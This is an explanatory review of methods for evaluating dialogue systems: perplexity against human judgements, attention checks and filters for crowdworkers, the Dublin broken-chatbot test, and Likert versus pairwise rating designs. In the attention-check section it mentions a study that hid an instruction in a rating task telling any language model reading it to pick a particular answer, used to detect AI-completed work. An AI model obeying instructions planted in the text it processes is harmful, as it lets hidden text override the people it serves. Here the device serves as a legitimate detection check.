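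More prediction training does not always make a model a better starting point for fine-tuning either. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared two copies of a small model, one trained on 2.3 trillion tokens and the other on 3 trillion. After both were trained to follow instructions, the 3-trillion-token copy scored over 2 per cent lower on several standard tests.

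In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024) took pretrained language models and trained them further on just 2,000 short passages, until the models could predict those passages almost perfectly. Each model then continued the openings of 300 other texts, and three freelance raters compared each continuation with the original author's. The last column gives the share of judgements in which the rater preferred the model's text or thought the two equally good, for texts of 256 tokens including the opening.

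| Model | Decoding | Perplexity | Preferred or equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | most probable token | 9.7 | 34.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | most probable token | 13.1 | 25.6% |
| DeepSeek, 7 billion | most probable token | 12.7 | 17.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | random sampling | 13.1 | 38.5% |
| DeepSeek, 7 billion | random sampling | 12.7 | 35.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, after the extra training | most probable token | 103 | 42.9% |
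| DeepSeek, 7 billion, after the extra training | most probable token | 94.7 | 45.2% |

The first two rows agree with Google's finding, since the Llama model with the lower perplexity did better with the same decoding. DeepSeek had almost the same perplexity as the smaller Llama model but did clearly worse. DeepSeek and Llama split text into tokens differently, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the pattern of perplexity working best as a metric within one model family.

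After the extra training, the Llama model's perplexity rose almost eightfold, but its human ratings improved greatly. The model had become overconfident, and the average probability it gave its first-choice word had risen from 48 to 74 per cent. When the human author had used a different word, the model gave that word a tiny probability, which perplexity penalises heavily. Readers see only the words the model chose, and those were less repetitive than before.

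Much of the improvement came from decoding. Random sampling alone took the original Llama model from 25.6 to 38.5 per cent without changing its perplexity. The extra training added another 4.4 points. That is about 1.9 standard errors if all 900 judgements for each model were independent, but they were not, because three raters judged each text. The study therefore shows that a model with very poor perplexity can write text that people like about as much as text from ordinary sampling, but not that the extra training beats ordinary sampling. It tested continuations of stories and articles, not conversation.

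A follow-up, *Beyond Temperature* (2026), reports the same pattern without human raters. Perplexity on held-out text rose more than tenfold, and the share of distinct tokens in the model's own text rose from about 0.3 to 0.7. The researchers interpret this as better writing, but variety is a weak measure of quality, since a list of random words would score even higher.

Other recent work uses "perplexity" for a different measurement. In generative perplexity, a second model scores text written by the first, so the score does depend on decoding. It favours predictable text, including repetition. *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (2026) compares two text generators and reports a case in which a 4.6-fold advantage in generative perplexity brought no gain in judged quality. The generator with the better score often repeated chunks of sensible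 sentences. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) argues for replacing the measure. In that study, nine people compared samples from twelve generators, with only a few dozen comparisons each, so the researchers could sort the generators only into broad tiers.

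## The Dublin experiments (2022): filtering out inattentive workers

Comparing perplexity with human ratings is only useful if the raters have read the replies, and some have not. The ConvAI2 organisers had to discard all their volunteers' ratings, including a 5 out of 5 for a spam chat. Ji and colleagues, most of whom worked at two universities in Dublin, wanted to keep the reliable ratings and drop the rest. They had workers chat with several real chatbots and one they had broken on purpose, then excluded anyone who did not score the broken one clearly below the others. Most earlier studies had used simpler checks.

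### Kinds of attention check

An instructed answer is a line in the task that tells the worker what to click. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) hid one in a text that people had to rate, asking them to "ignore the question and select '6'". The same line told any language model reading it to choose 1, in case a worker had used AI to do the task. *ConVAWG* (2026), a study of computer-written conversations, told annotators to tick a particular message, and those who missed more than two of these checks risked exclusion. Such checks catch people who read nothing, but they do not show whether anyone thought about the ratings, and experienced workers can scan for them. *Can we trust online crowdworkers?* (2020) cites research showing that online workers watch for attention checks.

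A gold item is a question to which the researcher already knows the answer. *How To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (2020) opened its task with a few questions that had obvious answers, did not tell workers they were a test, and blocked anyone who failed three times. Gold items catch people who answer at random, but they are less reliable when the task is to rate conversations. Ji and colleagues point out that if the gold items are all good conversations, a worker who gives everything a high score passes, and they say that many workers try this.

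Time limits are meant to catch people who click through too fast. *DialCrowd 2.0* (Huynh, Chiang and colleagues, 2022) describes a toolkit for dialogue studies that flags any worker whose completion time is more than two standard deviations from the average. A very short time may indicate a program, and a very long one a worker who did not understand the task. The rule can miss fast workers when completion times vary widely. If a task takes seven minutes on average with a standard deviation of four, the lower limit is minus one minute, so even an instant answer passes.

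An approval-rate threshold admits only workers whose past tasks other researchers have nearly always accepted. *Leveraging Explicit Reasoning for Inference Integration in Commonsense-Augmented Dialogue Models* (2024) required a 98 per cent approval rate and at least 10,000 approved tasks, and still received nonsensical explanations. The researchers then chose workers by what they wrote in a trial task. Krippendorff's alpha among those workers ranged from 0.442 for naturalness to 0.595 for specificity. Zheng and colleagues had required a 99 per cent approval rate, but their raters had an alpha of 0.069. Approval rates are a poor guide to quality partly because many researchers pay for poor work. A worker whose ratings Ji and colleagues discarded could still be paid.

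A reverse-worded statement says the opposite of an earlier one, for example "The conversation was boring" a few questions after "The conversation was interesting". Someone who fully agrees with both has probably not read them. This check only works if the statements are true opposites, and many pairs are not. A chatbot can be both fluent and repetitive, so a worker can agree with both descriptions without contradiction.

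The sixth kind, the repeated question, asks the same thing twice and compares the answers.

### What a repeated question catches

Suppose a worker rates a reply from 1 to 5 and later rates the same reply again. If the worker clicks at random, all 25 pairs of scores are equally likely. Five pairs match exactly (20 per cent) and another eight differ by one point, so the two scores are within one point of each other 52 per cent of the time. If a check uses two repeated replies, requiring exact matches on both lets through 4 per cent of random clickers, while allowing a one-point difference on each lets through 27 per cent.

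A worker who always clicks 5 passes every repeated question under every rule, so adding more repeats does not help. A reverse-worded statement will expose this worker at once. The toolkit of Huynh and colleagues also flags workers who give the same answer to every question.

Requiring exact matches can also remove careful people. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators scored how similar two AI replies were on a five-point scale. After a long gap, they saw some pairs again with the two replies in reverse order. Out of 24 repeats, they gave the same score 16 times for overall similarity, 18 times for form and 19 times for meaning. Someone who matches 18 times out of 24 has a 56 per cent chance of matching on both of two repeats. Requiring exact matches on two repeats would therefore remove 44 per cent of people this consistent, along with 96 per cent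 of random clickers.

Gros, Li and Yu (2022) repeated an exchange to filter out inattentive workers in *Robots-Dont-Cry*, a dialogue study. Mechanical Turk workers read 15 short exchanges and answered four questions about each on a scale of 1 to 5, including whether a machine could truthfully give the reply. A chatbot could not truthfully say that a film made it cry, for example. The ninth exchange was a copy of the third. The researchers squared the difference between a worker's two answers to each question, added up the four squares and rejected the worker if the total was above 8.

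The check allows four answers that each moved by one point, a total of 4, but not one answer that moved by three points, which gives 9. A worker who clicked at random would pass about 22 per cent of the time, and one who clicked 5 throughout would always pass. Gros and colleagues therefore added three more checks, which rejected workers whose answers hardly varied, who were far off on an exchange with an obvious answer, or who gave low ratings with almost no explanation. Only 47.0 per cent of the surveys passed all four checks.

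Even among those workers, people who had given a 3 repeated it only about half the time, while those who had given a 1 or a 5 repeated it more than 80 per cent of the time. Requiring exact matches would therefore favour people who use the ends of the scale over those who use the middle. Workers who passed also did not always give good reasons for their ratings. When the researchers read 215 explanations for middling or low ratings, the largest group, 80, were unclear, such as "It is very useful and also comfortable".

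Machine translation researchers often combine repeated items with deliberately spoiled ones. *Crosslingual Optimized Metric for Translation Assessment of Indian Languages* (2025) put one good and one bad translation, and a repeat of each, into every batch of 44. Excluding raters who scored the bad translation inconsistently removed 4.7 per cent of the ratings, while excluding those who did not tell the good translation from the bad one removed 14.6 per cent. Spoiled items are designed to expose workers who score consistently without noticing quality.

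### How many workers fail

The share of workers that researchers exclude varies widely. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026) had people rate transcripts in which one person recommends films to another, and excluded very few of them. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (Haq, Castilho and Graham, 2025), a later study from Dublin, excluded far more. Its workers read or listened to translations and scored them from 0 to 100. *ChatBench* (2025) used a single attention question that was easier than the rest of its task.

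| Study | Platform | Checks | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ChatBench* | Prolific | One easy question | 0.5% |
| Müller and colleagues | Prolific | Two instructed answers, a nonsense conversation, a time check | 6% |
| *How To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* | Mechanical Turk | Obvious questions at the start | 49% |
| Gros and colleagues | Mechanical Turk | Repeated question, variety of answers, obvious items, explanations | 53% |
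| Haq and colleagues | Mechanical Turk | Repeated and spoiled translations | 81% (reading), 80% (listening) |

The two low figures come from Prolific and the three high ones from Mechanical Turk, but the checks also differ, and a pass rate depends partly on how hard the check was. The table therefore cannot show how much of the gap is due to the workers. *The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research* (2021) acknowledges that its checks may have been too sensitive, and calculates that allowing participants one failure would have cut the share counted as inattentive to 4.61 per cent, or 26 of 564.

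There is good reason not to exclude workers for failing a single attention check. *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (2026) examines a survey with four instructed-answer checks, on favourite colour, current feelings, websites and political interest. If all four measured the same trait well, people who passed one would nearly always pass the others. But the correlations between the checks were only modest, and the number of people who passed varied from check to check, so those who pass a given check are not necessarily the attentive ones.

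Some researchers leave out attention checks. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024) gives two reasons. Some people find the checks controlling and fail them on purpose, and excluding those who fail leaves too few young and less educated people in the sample. *Can we trust online crowdworkers?* describes an unsettled debate over whether checks distort the answers that follow. One group argued that they may, especially if they look very different from the main task, while another found in experiments that common checks did not.

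A bad answer can also be the researcher's fault. A vague question can mislead a careful worker, whose answer then looks the same in the data as a careless worker's. Huynh and colleagues cite their own survey of 56 language tasks on Mechanical Turk in one week of August 2021. A quarter of the tasks had technical faults, and over a quarter had instructions that were incomplete, ambiguous or unrelated to the task.

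Filtering workers by how much they agree with one another also risks removing honest ones. *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (2017), which collected 1-to-5 ratings of replies to Twitter messages, dropped anyone who failed an attention question or whose kappa with other raters was below 0.2. People who care about different things in a conversation will honestly disagree, and the kappa cutoff removes whoever is in the minority. The remaining workers then agree with one another more than the public would.

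Whether filtering is worthwhile despite these drawbacks depends on how many workers are careless. Suppose 40 per cent click at random. They give every chatbot the same score on average, so the gap between two chatbots shrinks to 60 per cent of its true size. If the scores are about as spread out as those of a wholly careful crowd, detecting the gap takes (1/0.6)², or 2.8, times as many ratings as that crowd would need. If the researcher discards the random clickers, they have to collect only 1/0.6, or 1.7, times as many. If the filter also removes a third of the careful workers, that figure rises to 2.5, which eliminates most of the saving.

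Random clicking is therefore more likely to blur the differences between chatbots than to change their order, and *Spot The Bot* (2020) gives some support for this. Its raters guess whether each speaker in a conversation is a person or a program, so the researchers could measure each rater's accuracy. The ranking of chatbots stayed stable when they left out everyone who was right less than 75 per cent of the time. A careless worker who submits hundreds of ratings could do more damage, so Smith and colleagues limited each worker to one conversation per chatbot or pair of chatbots with each method.

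### A chatbot broken on purpose

The method behind the Dublin experiments began in machine translation. In *Can Machine Translation Systems be Evaluated by the Crowd Alone?*, Graham, Baldwin and colleagues asked workers to score 100 translations in a row. Ten of these also appeared in a spoiled version, with words missing or duplicated, and another ten appeared twice. At least 40 other translations separated the two items in each pair. The researchers then tested whether a worker's scores dropped more between a translation and its spoiled version than they changed between two identical translations. Workers had to be consistent with their own scores, but did not have to agree with an expert or anyone else.

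Graham was also one of the Dublin team, which adapted the idea to live conversation. A worker on Mechanical Turk chatted with six chatbots in random order without knowing which was which, sending each at least ten messages on a subject of the worker's own choice. Five were real chatbots and one was broken. After each chat, the worker moved a slider to show how far they agreed with seven statements:

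- It was obvious that they were talking to a chatbot and not a person ("robotic").
- The conversation was interesting.
- The conversation was fun or enjoyable.
- The chatbot was consistent throughout.
- Its English was fluent and natural throughout.
- It kept being repetitive.
- It stayed on topic.

The slider ran from 0 to 100, with labels only at its ends, "strongly disagree" and "strongly agree". Ji and colleagues avoided words such as "poor" and "good" along the scale because people interpret them differently. For "robotic" and "repetitive", where agreement is bad, they reversed the scores by subtracting them from 100.

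The broken chatbot picked each reply at random from the training conversations, regardless of what the worker had written, and replaced a run of words in it with words from another conversation. In a reply of nine to 15 words, it replaced four. When a worker in one published chat said they would love to be a pilot, the chatbot answered, "I i am 4 felicia!"

Each worker thus gave 35 ratings to real chatbots and seven to the broken one. Ji and colleagues tested whether the broken chatbot's scores were lower by more than chance would explain, and discarded all the ratings of any worker with a p-value of 0.05 or more. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the worker made no real distinction between them. The test's advantage over gold items is that a worker who puts every slider at 100 shows no such difference and fails. A worker who scores at random would pass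 at most about one time in 20 if the ratings were independent, but they are not quite independent, because the seven ratings of one chat tend to rise and fall together. A worker who makes up an overall verdict on each chat will rate the broken chatbot lowest one time in six.

### Putting harsh and generous workers on one scale

The researchers also standardised each worker's scores. They subtracted the worker's own average from each score and divided by the worker's own standard deviation:

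z = (score − worker's average) / worker's standard deviation.

Suppose a harsh worker gives three chatbots 20, 30 and 40, and a generous one gives them 60, 75 and 90. The averages are 30 and 75, and the standard deviations are about 8.2 and 12.2. Both workers' standardised scores are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Standardising removes the differences in generosity and in how much of the slider each worker uses.

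Standardising each worker's scores discards real information if workers talk to different chatbots. Each worker in the study talked to five of the ten real chatbots in one task. If one worker drew the five best and another the five worst, both sets would have about the same average after standardising, which would hide the difference in quality. Random assignment makes such a lopsided draw rare, and the broken chatbot, which everyone talked to, gives the scores a common low point. Standardised scores also don't measure absolute quality. Zero is the worker's average, so a chatbot with a positive score may still be poor.

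### Who passed

Ji and colleagues ran the experiment twice with identical settings. In a third run, they assigned workers a topic from the chatbot's persona instead of letting them choose one.

| Run | Workers | Passed | Conversations kept | Minutes per conversation, passed | Minutes per conversation, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, free choice of subject | 249 | 69.5% | 1,075 of 1,525 | 6.53 | 7.04 |
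| Second, free choice of subject | 248 | 56.0% | 838 of 1,480 | 6.87 | 7.58 |
| Third, given subject | 248 | 69.0% | 1,030 of 1,450 | 6.60 | 6.70 |

The gap between the first two pass rates is more than three standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance. The researchers had changed nothing between the runs, so the crowd on Mechanical Turk must have differed.

In all three runs, workers who failed the checks took slightly longer than those who passed, so a minimum time would not have caught them. They may have left the window open while doing something else, but nobody tested this. But in *QAScore* (2022), a study of computer-written questions that also used repeated and spoiled items on Mechanical Turk, workers who passed usually took longer.

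Message length separated the two groups better. Workers who passed wrote a median of 63 words per conversation, compared with 48 for those who failed. ConvAI2's volunteers wrote a median of 28, though they were not required to send ten messages. The Dublin researchers filtered on ratings alone, so the longer messages are independent evidence that the workers who passed made more effort.

Workers who passed also agreed with each other more than those who failed. Ji and colleagues correlated the ratings of pairs of workers who had done the same task. The most common correlation was between 0.6 and 0.7 among workers who passed, while correlations among those who failed were spread over almost the whole possible range, as they would be for random scores. The filter may have produced part of this agreement, since any two workers who passed had both marked the broken chatbot down.

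Some of the workers who failed were probably careful. If a worker sincerely scored the broken chatbot one standard deviation below the others on average, a standard test would still miss the difference between a fifth and a third of the time, depending on the version used. This assumes independent ratings, with only seven for the broken chatbot and 35 for the others. Graham and colleagues warned that their filter could be too strict for some genuine workers, and did not use it alone to decide who got paid. The Dublin team followed the same policy.

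Workers received $0.99 for six conversations, which averaged 6.68 minutes each in the first run. That is about $1.50 an hour, while Huynh and colleagues recommend at least $15. It is unclear whether better pay would have improved the ratings. Huynh and colleagues cite studies in which higher pay improved quality, made no difference, or improved it at first and then reduced it. When Graham and colleagues raised the payment for a batch of translations to $1 or more, they attracted many more workers whose ratings were useless but whom they still had to pay.

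### The same ranking twice

The ten chatbots came from ParlAI and covered five designs, each with and without a persona. The table gives their standardised scores, averaged over the seven statements. The first three designs pick a reply that a person wrote earlier, and the last two generate their own.

| Chatbot | First run | Second run | Given subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-encoder | 0.534 | 0.455 | 0.552 |
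| Poly-encoder | 0.419 | 0.344 | 0.376 |
| Bi-encoder, persona | 0.318 | 0.423 | 0.422 |
| Key-value memory network | 0.262 | 0.245 | 0.322 |
| Key-value memory network, persona | 0.189 | 0.154 | 0.222 |
| Poly-encoder, persona | 0.173 | 0.260 | 0.273 |
| Sequence-to-sequence | −0.087 | 0.002 | −0.139 |
| Sequence-to-sequence, persona | −0.201 | −0.258 | −0.267 |
| LSTM, persona | −0.217 | −0.218 | −0.198 |
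| LSTM | −0.243 | −0.202 | −0.240 |

The standardised scores from the first two runs correlated at 0.969. The runs shared a design but had separate sets of conversations, on subjects the workers picked. The raw scores correlated at 0.959, so standardising contributed little to this result. Six of the seven statements had correlations between 0.899 and 0.960, while "robotic" had a correlation of 0.646. The instructions had already told workers that they would be talking to a chatbot, so asking whether this was obvious was odd, and people may have answered in different ways.

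In all three runs, the six chatbots that pick human-written replies scored above the four that write their own, and this gap accounts for most of the 0.969 correlation. Among the top six, the correlation between the first two runs is still good, at about 0.82. The bi-encoder came first both times, but the poly-encoder with a persona moved from sixth to fourth. Ji and colleagues also tested every pair of chatbots for a significant difference, and 82 per cent of their conclusions at the 0.05 level were the same in both runs.

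In Persona-Chat, personas had not made conversations more engaging. The Dublin experiments compared five designs with and without a persona in each of three runs, and the version without one scored higher in 13 of the 15 comparisons. In the first run, a persona raised the consistency score of only one design, the key-value memory network.

### Word overlap against the ratings

Ji and colleagues tested several automatic metrics by computing them on the ConvAI2 test set and correlating the scores with the filtered human ratings. The metrics included BLEU and other word-overlap scores such as ROUGE-L, which measures the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both the reply and the reference reply, even with other words in between.

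| Metric | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| BLEU-4 (runs of up to four words) | −0.883 |
| GLEU (a variant of BLEU) | −0.816 |
| ROUGE-L | −0.799 |
| BLEU-1 (single words) | −0.707 |
| METEOR (matches single words) | −0.321 |

All five correlations are negative, so the chatbots with more word overlap tended to be liked less. With ten chatbots, a correlation must be above about 0.63 or below about -0.63 to be significant at the 0.05 level. Four of the five are, but METEOR's may be due to chance. In the 2016 study of Twitter and Ubuntu replies, the correlations between word overlap and ratings were weak but mostly not negative.

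The difference between the two kinds of chatbot probably explains much of this. A chatbot that writes its own replies tends to produce common phrases, which often appear in the reference reply too. One that picks a ready-made human sentence may say something sensible in entirely different words. Word-overlap scores would then be higher for the kind of chatbot these workers liked less, and the result might not hold among chatbots of the same kind.

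Metrics that do not use a reference reply did better. One of them, FED, calculates how likely DialoGPT, the Microsoft chatbot that Google compared with Meena, would be to follow a conversation with a compliment or with a complaint such as "Stop repeating yourself!" FED's correlation with the overall human score was 0.590 with one size of DialoGPT and 0.530 with another. With ten chatbots, neither was statistically distinguishable from 0. Its correlations with the human ratings of repetitiveness were 0.841 and 0.752.

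### What the filter cannot show

Recognising that "I i am 4 felicia!" is nonsense takes a few seconds. A worker could notice the broken chatbot, push its sliders to the bad end, score the other five at random and still very likely pass. The filter removes people who pay no attention at all, but it gives no direct evidence that the rest can tell a good chatbot from a slightly better one, which is what a developer usually needs to know. Results from the two runs matched almost perfectly on the large gap between the two kinds of chatbot, and less well on the small gaps within each kind.

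The 2025 translation study by Haq and colleagues shows that attentive workers can still judge quality poorly. Only a fifth of workers passed a similar filter, and those who did had correctly given low scores to sentences with scrambled words. They compared ten sets of translations, nine by machines and one by people, with a reference translation. The human set came last, whether workers read the translations or heard them. That judgement was wrong, or at least one that few translators would accept. Earlier research suggests that crowd workers prefer literal translations and mark down a human one that departs from the reference.

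A decoy closer in quality to the real chatbots would make the check harder. It would exclude more of the workers who only notice gibberish, but also more of the careful workers whose taste differs from the researcher's. A 2019 check by See and colleagues had already run into this problem because it relied on readers finding a human more interesting than a chatbot.

Müller and colleagues found that workers still disagreed considerably after a filter of this kind. They kept 117 workers, all of whom had rated a nonsensical control conversation as worse than the rest. An average of five workers rated each of 200 film conversations on 18 qualities, and the researchers estimated how much of the variation in scores came from real differences between conversations. For a single rating, the share was 30 per cent for satisfaction, 28 per cent for usefulness and 12 per cent for humanness. Averaging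 five workers' scores raised it to 69 per cent for satisfaction but only 41 per cent for humanness. When the researchers did not account for some workers being stricter than others, the single-rating estimate fell to zero for 17 of the 18 qualities, which strongly supports correcting for each worker's habits, as the Dublin team did.

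## Five ways to ask (2022): Likert ratings against side-by-side choices

Ji and colleagues removed inattentive workers but used only one kind of question, a slider for rating one chatbot at a time. Even careful workers can give imprecise answers if the question doesn't suit the comparison. Smith and colleagues at Facebook AI Research tested how much the question matters by evaluating four closely related chatbots with five rating methods.

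### Four chatbots and five methods

The chatbots were all versions of BlenderBot, which Roller and colleagues had built at the same laboratory two years earlier. The main version had 2.7 billion parameters and the 20-token minimum that had made its replies more engaging. Its developers trained it on discussions from the website Reddit, then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on conversations collected for the purpose. Smith and colleagues compared it with three others, each of which differed in one respect:

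- Reply length: the same model without the 20-token minimum, so its replies were shorter.
- Model size: a version with 90 million parameters, a thirtieth as many, and the same training data.
- Fine-tuning: a model of the full size with only the Reddit training.

In the live chats, the worker played a character described in two sentences. Every conversation opened with "Hi!" and ended when each side had sent six messages. The researchers asked about preference (whom the worker would rather talk to at length), humanness and interestingness, and they asked in five ways:

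- Per-turn labels. The worker chats with one chatbot and marks whether each reply is engaging, human-like or interesting.
- Likert ratings. At the end of the same chat, the worker rates the chatbot from 1 to 5 on each quality.
- Per-turn choices. After each message, the worker sees two replies, one from each chatbot, picks the better one and says why. The chat continues from the chosen reply, so its history mixes the two chatbots, which can hide faults such as one of them repeating itself.
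- Whole-dialogue choices. The worker reads two finished conversations side by side, each between a person and a chatbot, and picks the better chatbot.
- Whole-dialogue choices on self-chat. The task is the same, but each chatbot has been talking to a copy of itself.

The table gives the main version's win rate against each of the others, in per cent. The first two methods don't compare chatbots directly, so the researchers repeatedly drew ratings of two chatbots at random and counted how often the main version's ratings were higher.

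| Contrast | Question | Per-turn labels | Likert | Per-turn choices | Whole-dialogue choices | Same, self-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Preference | 55 | 58 | 74 | 77 | 82 |
| | Humanness | 52 | 59 | 79 | 77 | 83 |
| | Interestingness | 60 | 65 | 84 | 85 | 73 |
| Size | Preference | 59 | 60 | 49 | 56 | 55 |
| | Humanness | 52 | 66 | 54 | 61 | 55 |
| | Interestingness | 55 | 64 | 55 | 59 | 57 |
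| Fine-tuning | Preference | 64 | 71 | 93 | 70 | 66 |
| | Humanness | 62 | 73 | 93 | 54 | 61 |
| | Interestingness | 60 | 70 | 85 | 59 | 64 |

### A different method for each contrast

Workers strongly preferred longer replies in side-by-side choices, but Likert ratings showed little of this preference. On the 1-to-5 scale, the main version averaged 4.19 for preference and the version with short replies averaged 4.02. With about 68 conversations for each chatbot and a standard deviation of about 1, that gap is only one standard error. Smith and colleagues suggest that workers notice length mainly when they can see both chatbots at once. The reasons workers typed support this, as they used words such as "detailed" and "information" for the longer replies and "simple", "short" and "direct" for the others.

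For fine-tuning, per-turn choices gave 85 to 93 per cent, far above the 70 to 73 per cent for Likert ratings. The Reddit-only model often gave replies that did not fit the conversation. Smith and colleagues suppose that this is obvious to a person waiting for an answer but less so to someone reading two transcripts afterwards. Consistent with this, whole-dialogue choices on human chats gave only 54 to 70 per cent. Workers who preferred the fine-tuned model wrote that its replies followed on from what they had said, while those who chose the Reddit-only model tended to name a topic, such as Paris or a robot.

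Part of the lead comes from how the researchers counted. For per-turn choices, they left out the opening reply and counted each conversation as a win for the chatbot chosen in most of the remaining five turns. A majority vote pushes a win rate away from 50 per cent, as it did for the human scores in the Meena study. When each choice is counted separately, the fine-tuned model wins 75 to 84 per cent, which is still the best result of the five methods, but by a smaller margin.

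In comparisons of model size, Likert ratings gave the larger model its highest win rates, 60 to 66 per cent, while per-turn choices were split almost evenly. On the first reply, the larger model lost about 70 per cent of the choices, apparently because the smaller one was much more likely to answer "Hi!" with a greeting.

Calling the Likert ratings the most sensitive here assumes that the larger model was better. Smith and colleagues expected it to be, and treated a win rate nearer to 100 per cent as a sign of a better method. But an earlier test with whole-dialogue choices on self-chat had found no significant difference between these two models. If people like them equally, a method that gives the larger model a 66 per cent win rate is misleading. The evidence for fine-tuning is firmer, because all five methods favour the same model and differ only in how strongly.

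The study has only three contrasts, and Smith and colleagues say many more pairs would be needed to predict which method suits which comparison. They also tried mixing per-turn and whole-dialogue choices in a ratio of one to five. The mixture did fairly well on length but gave only 65 to 69 per cent for fine-tuning, so it did not replace either method.

### What the ratings cost

After filtering, per-turn choices took an average of 5.73 worker hours per question for each pair of chatbots, and whole-dialogue choices took 6.03. The two methods that rate one chatbot at a time shared a single chat and took 4.39 hours per chatbot for all three questions. Comparing three pairs on three questions therefore took about 52 hours with per-turn choices and 54 with whole-dialogue choices, while rating all four chatbots one at a time took about 18.

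These totals don't yield equally precise results, so Smith and colleagues also estimated how many hours each method would need to reach a statistically significant difference. The methods ranked in roughly the same order as they did for win rates. The fastest method therefore also depends on the contrast being tested, although single ratings become more attractive as the number of chatbots grows, because the number of pairs grows much faster.

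### Late replies and different days

The same workers labelled each reply and then rated the whole chat, so the researchers could fit a regression that predicted the Likert rating from the labels for the six replies. Later replies generally had more weight, which suggests a recency effect. The cause may not be forgetting, because nonsense in the fifth message may harm a chat more than a dull greeting at the start.

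Likert ratings and per-turn labels also depended heavily on the day of collection, perhaps because different workers were online. The researchers ran all four chatbots at the same time to keep the comparison fair.

To measure repeatability, Smith and colleagues split each set of ratings into blocks of 45 worker minutes and calculated a win rate for each block. The standard deviation between blocks was 14 to 16 points for Likert ratings, 8 to 11 for per-turn choices and 6 to 9 for whole-dialogue choices on self-chat. These figures are weak evidence about drift, because a block contains only about a dozen Likert-rated chats but many more choices, and smaller samples vary more even if the crowd never changes.

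### Tuning the question

The whole-dialogue method is ACUTE-Eval, which Li and colleagues developed at the same laboratory in 2019. The study of 28 versions of one chatbot had just found that side-by-side choices could distinguish versions with similar interestingness ratings. Li and colleagues made that kind of comparison a standard procedure and also tested how to word the question.

They took one pair of conversations, one with a person and the other with a weak, repetitive chatbot, and showed it to about 20 workers for each of several wordings. They used another pair for questions about knowledge. For each of the 13 wordings, they measured the share of workers who gave the most common answer. "Which speaker is more boring to talk to?" got 69.6 per cent agreement, while a version that made workers call one speaker interesting and the other boring got 86.7 per cent. For engagingness, the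 best wording was "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?", at 87.5 per cent. Smith and colleagues reused the questions that got the highest agreement.

Twenty answers are too few to rank wordings. Even the gap between 69.6 and 86.7 per cent is about 1.3 standard errors, and the results for the three engagingness questions differed by no more than one worker in 20. Li and colleagues also note that workers can agree closely without having understood a question as intended. The tuned questions are reasonable choices, but there is only weak evidence that they are better than the alternatives.

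ACUTE-Eval also had mixed results against Likert ratings. On conversations about topics from Wikipedia, it found a significant difference in engagingness for eight pairs of speakers, and Likert ratings did so for six. On Persona-Chat conversations, nine pairs had published Likert ratings for engagingness. Those ratings separated five of the pairs, while ACUTE-Eval separated three when it used chats with people and all nine when it used self-chat. Self-chat was the most sensitive, but some of what it detects, such as the breakdown of Hugging Face's chatbot, may never affect a human partner. In 2020, Roller and colleagues used self-chat for intermediate decisions and chats with people for the final evaluation.

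### Numbers instead of five points

A rating scale can also be too coarse. Santhanam and Shaikh (2019), in *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, asked whether workers agree more when they can give any number. Their workers on Mechanical Turk rated replies by three chatbots in 50 Reddit conversations for readability and coherence, with a different group of 40 for each of four methods:

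- A Likert rating from 1 to 6.
- A number from 0 to 999, where the human reply counts as 100.
- A number in the same manner, where a formula sets the value of the human reply.
- A ranking of the replies from best to worst.

They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the replies rather than from the raters. The table's last two columns give the correlation between each method's readability and coherence scores, and the average time workers took.

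| Method | Agreement, readability | Agreement, coherence | Correlation of the two qualities | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likert, 1 to 6 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 33 |
| Number, human reply fixed at 100 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 42.8 |
| Number, human reply set by formula | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 43 |
| Ranking | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 32.5 |

Santhanam and Shaikh conclude that continuous scales are more reliable than Likert ratings, but the correlations suggest that part of the gain came from showing workers a reference value. Workers who saw one rated readability and coherence almost identically, so they may have agreed with one another because they judged how close a reply came to the human one and answered both questions accordingly. Santhanam and Shaikh suspect that the reference value influenced the workers and planned to study it further. Their workers also judged single replies by chatbots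 of similar design, whereas Smith and colleagues' rated whole conversations, so the two studies do not test the same thing.

The Dublin experiments also used continuous sliders, but showed no reference value, so they avoid this problem. None of these studies compared such a slider directly with a five-point scale on the same conversations.

### How many choices are enough

Before collecting any ratings, a researcher can calculate how many choices are needed to detect a given difference. The usual standard is to accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and demand an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. The number of independent choices is then roughly

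n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / d²,

where d is the distance between the true win rate and 0.5. The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent risk, the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance, and 0.25 is the variance of a single choice between equals. For a true win rate of 60 per cent, d is 0.1 and n is 196. For 55 per cent it is 784, and for 52 per cent it is 4,900. Halving the difference quadruples the work.

In *Towards Credible Human Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialog Systems Using Interactive Setup*, Liu, Lange and colleagues (2023) objected that Smith and colleagues had assumed in advance which chatbot was better and had kept collecting data until they got a significant result. Liu and colleagues instead fixed the number of turns first, then tested four chatbots built on GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, in 1,037 conversations with Mechanical Turk workers.

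They planned 196 turns when workers had to pick one of two replies, and 667 when workers could mark both replies, one or neither as appropriate. They describe the first method as more sensitive because it needs only 30 per cent of the sample, but much of the saving comes from looking for a larger difference. The 196 turns are for detecting a 60 per cent win rate, which is a 20-point gap because the other chatbot wins 40 per cent. The 667 turns are for detecting a 10-point gap between the shares of turns in which workers accepted each chatbot's reply.

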